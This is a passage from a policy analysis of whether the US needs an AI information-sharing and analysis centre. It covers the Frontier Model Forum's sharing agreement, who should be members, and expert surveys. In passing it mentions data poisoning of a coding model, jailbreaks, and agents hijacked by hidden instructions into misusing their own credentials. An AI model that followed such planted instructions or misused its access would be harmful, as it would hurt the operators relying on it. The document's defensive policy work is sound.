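The idea of AI desks comes from *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with money from Microsoft. The report came out nine months before the Action Plan. The workshop found no established channel for sharing information about AI like the ones for cybersecurity, and recommended that the federal agencies responsible for each sector use the ISACs for AI security. CSET also suggested that the sectors consider a central analysis centre for both attacks and safety failures, because somebody has to monitor these across all sectors. Even so, people often cite the report as an argument against a new body.

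A central body is more likely than separate sector desks to notice a fault that affects several sectors. Suppose a fault in one agent product harms six organisations in six sectors, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. A central body would have a 58% chance of receiving at least two reports (1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵), enough to suspect a common cause. Six separate desks would each receive at most one report, and would recognise the pattern only if they shared cases that looked minor to each of them.

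Separate desks would also require more specialists, who are scarce. Staffing one seat around the clock takes at least five people, so 16 sector centres would need 80, while a shared desk would need five. The sector centres could do without night cover for AI, but even one specialist would be a lot for a centre that serves small water utilities.

### What frontier developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains the agreement that they signed in March 2025. Members may share three kinds of information:

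- weaknesses in models, such as poisoned data or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards);
- threats to models, such as the methods and network addresses of people trying to steal or manipulate them;
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, at acting without supervision or at helping to develop biological weapons.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. A company may use a rival's report to test its own model, improve its defences or prepare for a similar incident, but not to make a better product. Without this limit, rivals would have little reason to tell each other how their models fail.

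By February 2026, members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used what they learned to build test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that could come from a scientist or from someone planning an attack. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete security improvements, but it has not published how many reports members exchanged or what changed as a result, so outsiders have little evidence for judging its account of its own work.

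The July break-in at Hugging Face showed the limits of such a small group. Hugging Face did not belong to the Forum, though OpenAI did, so the agreement gave Hugging Face no way to ask six developers at once whether the agents were theirs. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. A water utility would benefit from this only indirectly, when the developer of its model fixed a problem that another developer had found.

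### Developers, cloud companies and foreign firms

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that the federal plan has the wrong members. Their main concern is secret tampering, such as an intruder at an AI company who poisons the training data of a coding model that banks and government contractors then use. In their reading, the Action Plan's centre covers only infrastructure sectors that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop the most advanced models. They want a centre for five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) and the national security agencies.

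Banerjee and Aarne propose that agencies tell companies who is attacking them, which unpublished flaws threaten their systems and which operations are under way. Companies would report incidents, new methods of attack and early signs of a campaign. Banerjee and Aarne also want DHS to give explicit antitrust protection for sharing details of attacks such as data poisoning.

Banerjee and Aarne's reading of the Action Plan is plausible, but it is not the only one. Under the plan, information should move across the infrastructure sectors, but there is no rule on who may join. In February Cybersecurity Dive described the centre as one for the AI industry, and Andersen spoke of "supporting this industry". The government may therefore have always intended to include developers. Banerjee and Aarne's own list, however, includes no bank, hospital or water utility. That would suit a centre that protects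 AI companies from spies, but a centre that helps a town with a hijacked maintenance agent needs members from the town's sector.

Developers have a strong claim to membership because they sometimes see an attack before any victim does. Anthropic's own monitoring detected the espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025, and CNAS cites the case as a reason for AI companies and the government to share information. A developer can also close an attacker's account or change a model for every customer at once.

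The objection to including AI developers is that they are suppliers. A hospital may not want to describe a failure in front of the company that sold it the model, particularly if the two are about to argue over who pays for the damage. Developers may not want to describe a near miss in front of their customers. FS-ISAC handles a similar problem by admitting security suppliers as affiliates without access to members' reports and chat. An AI centre could likewise let operators talk among themselves, while sending each developer every report about its own model with the customer's name removed.

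Cloud companies hold evidence that nobody else has, such as Amazon's recordings of probable ARTEX agents. They also face physical danger, since Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the past year. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, rent out computers and sell software to infrastructure operators. If a centre gave each role its own seats, these three companies could outvote everyone else, so it would do better to give each company one vote.

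Whether to admit foreign firms is the hardest membership question. Attackers who used ARTEX relied mostly on Chinese models, and American operators can download models from several countries. If the developers of those models aren't members, the centre can't ask them to close an account or investigate a flaw. But a Chinese developer must report flaws in its products to its government within 48 hours, and American agencies would not brief a group that included one. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what export-control law allows them to share. The centre could admit firms from allied countries that don't require such reports, and send other foreign firms a warning, without the evidence behind it, when their product is involved.

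### AI as a seventeenth critical sector

Some of these questions would be easier if AI were a critical sector of its own, with a lead agency and a recognised group of companies. ARI, short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the non-profit behind the proposal of August 2026 to designate it as one. Its report uses four tests that CISA devised for new sectors:

1. Do the organisations form a coherent sector with common functions?
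2. Would a disruption seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety?
3. Do existing rules and institutions fail to manage the sector's risks?
4. Would the sector benefit from the coordination that comes with designation?

The case is strongest on the second test. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that so many services rely on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. The case is weaker on the first test. Their definition, as Johnson describes it, includes model weights, data centres, AI chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. People who run a chip factory worry about its machines and chemicals, and have little use for a warning about prompt injection. The definition also covers some companies that already belong to the information technology sector.

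Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that designation brings access to incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. He expects the government to treat at least the frontier models as critical one day, perhaps within an existing sector. He also predicts that departments will fight over who leads. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross them, but that experience is of limited use if the agency lacks the staff to take on a ninth.

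An AI centre doesn't have to wait for AI to be designated a critical infrastructure sector. Satellite companies have also asked for their own sector without getting one, but they still have the Space ISAC. Designation might narrow the AI-ISAC's membership if officials came to treat it as a body for AI companies and left their customers to the other 16 sectors.

### What a survey of experts found

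Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to establish which security projects matter most. They interviewed five senior specialists and drew up about 60 possible projects, which grew to 68 in the course of the study. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated the effort involved, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The study combined these figures as follows:

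cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Advance information and incident sharing" came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Neither rank belongs to an AI-ISAC, because Gekker and colleagues had merged three separate projects under that heading:

| Project that the experts scored | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
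| Better organisations for sharing, for example an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended procedures for reporting AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The government's intelligence accounts for the second place, and the reporting procedures for the sixth. The project that mentions an ISAC ranked seventh in importance and had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the three. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 55 for the procedures and 474 for the new organisation. The experts and researchers therefore judged the difficulty of the work, the crowdedness of the field, or some mixture of the two to be eight or nine times as great for the organisation as for the procedures. This is unsurprising, since a few people can write a procedure in months, whereas an organisation needs members, money and lawyers.

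The importance scores are rough. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. There were at most 14 raters, so two of them could have moved the ISAC project from seventh place to first by each changing a 4 to a 5. The experts also disagreed more about the ISAC project than about sharing intelligence. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies, but the recommendations they list as good for its business concern testing, auditing and standards rather than sharing.

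In the chapter on sharing, Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated organisation and say it could be far more effective than separate projects. This is their own judgement, not a result of the scoring. The organisers chose participants for their knowledge of AI, cybersecurity and national security rather than for experience of running a power station or a hospital, so the survey is better evidence about what would protect AI developers than about what a water utility needs.

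### Britain and the euro area

European governments have dealt with two of the same problems, access to secrets and the presence of regulators, though not specifically for AI. Britain placed its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency. The centre's staff can read secret reports and use them to write public advice, so small companies benefit without needing a security clearance. The American equivalent would be to put the AI-ISAC inside the NSA. Developers would get better intelligence, but some would hesitate to report an unfixed flaw to an agency whose work includes breaking into computers, and their foreign customers might object even more.

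CIISI-EU, the European Central Bank's sharing network for financial infrastructure, handles the second problem by relying on the barrier between central banks' security teams and their supervisors. That arrangement would suit an AI centre that included CAISI, which knows a lot about how advanced models behave but also evaluates them for the government. It works only if members trust the barrier. Central banks can offer other members something in return because they have their own payment systems to defend, and a government AI office would also have to offer something in return.

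### The case for using what already exists

IT-ISAC argues that the government does not need a new centre. AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has proposed a separate ISAC for phishing, which is another. Agencies can send intelligence about AI threats to the sector centres through channels that already carry sensitive material. IT-ISAC discusses AI threats in its own committees, and each sector's centre knows how to adapt a warning for its members.

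This argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A bank defends itself against an ARTEX intrusion by fixing exposed systems and watching its logins, and FS-ISAC can tell it how. The comparison with phishing is weaker for attacks on AI systems, because an AI system, unlike phishing, has a developer and other customers. When a hidden instruction hijacks an agent, somebody has to find them, and the customers may be in any industry. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for technology companies.

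Meserole made a similar case to a House subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He asked policymakers to strengthen the channels between developers, CAISI and the ISACs, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution. He runs one of those channels, so he too has a stake in the advice. He also said that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government are especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore. None of these operators belong to his Forum, and many towns have just left the MS-ISAC.

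Gold Eagle brings together AI developers, including makers of open models, and essential services, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. An AI-ISAC would need the same mix of members. But Gold Eagle handles flaws in products, and an agent's misuse of its own password may not involve one. The private AI-ISAC and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure could also do some of the work. Before adding a federal centre, DHS would need to find out who reports to these groups and whether their warnings reach anyone outside them.

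Existing bodies could probably handle most AI reports if somebody connected them. They lack a small team that receives unusual cases from every sector centre, looks for a model or product the cases have in common, and can phone any developer at night. The National Council of ISACs or IT-ISAC could host this team, with funding from both developers and the government so that neither could close it alone. It could start with a handful of analysts and would not need thousands of new members. The Council was already considering an AI working group in March, though mainly to compare how the centres themselves use AI.

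Such a team would still depend on developers to report their own problems, as OpenAI would have had to do before the July break-in at Hugging Face. A new federal centre would also depend on voluntary reports, unless Congress also made reporting compulsory.
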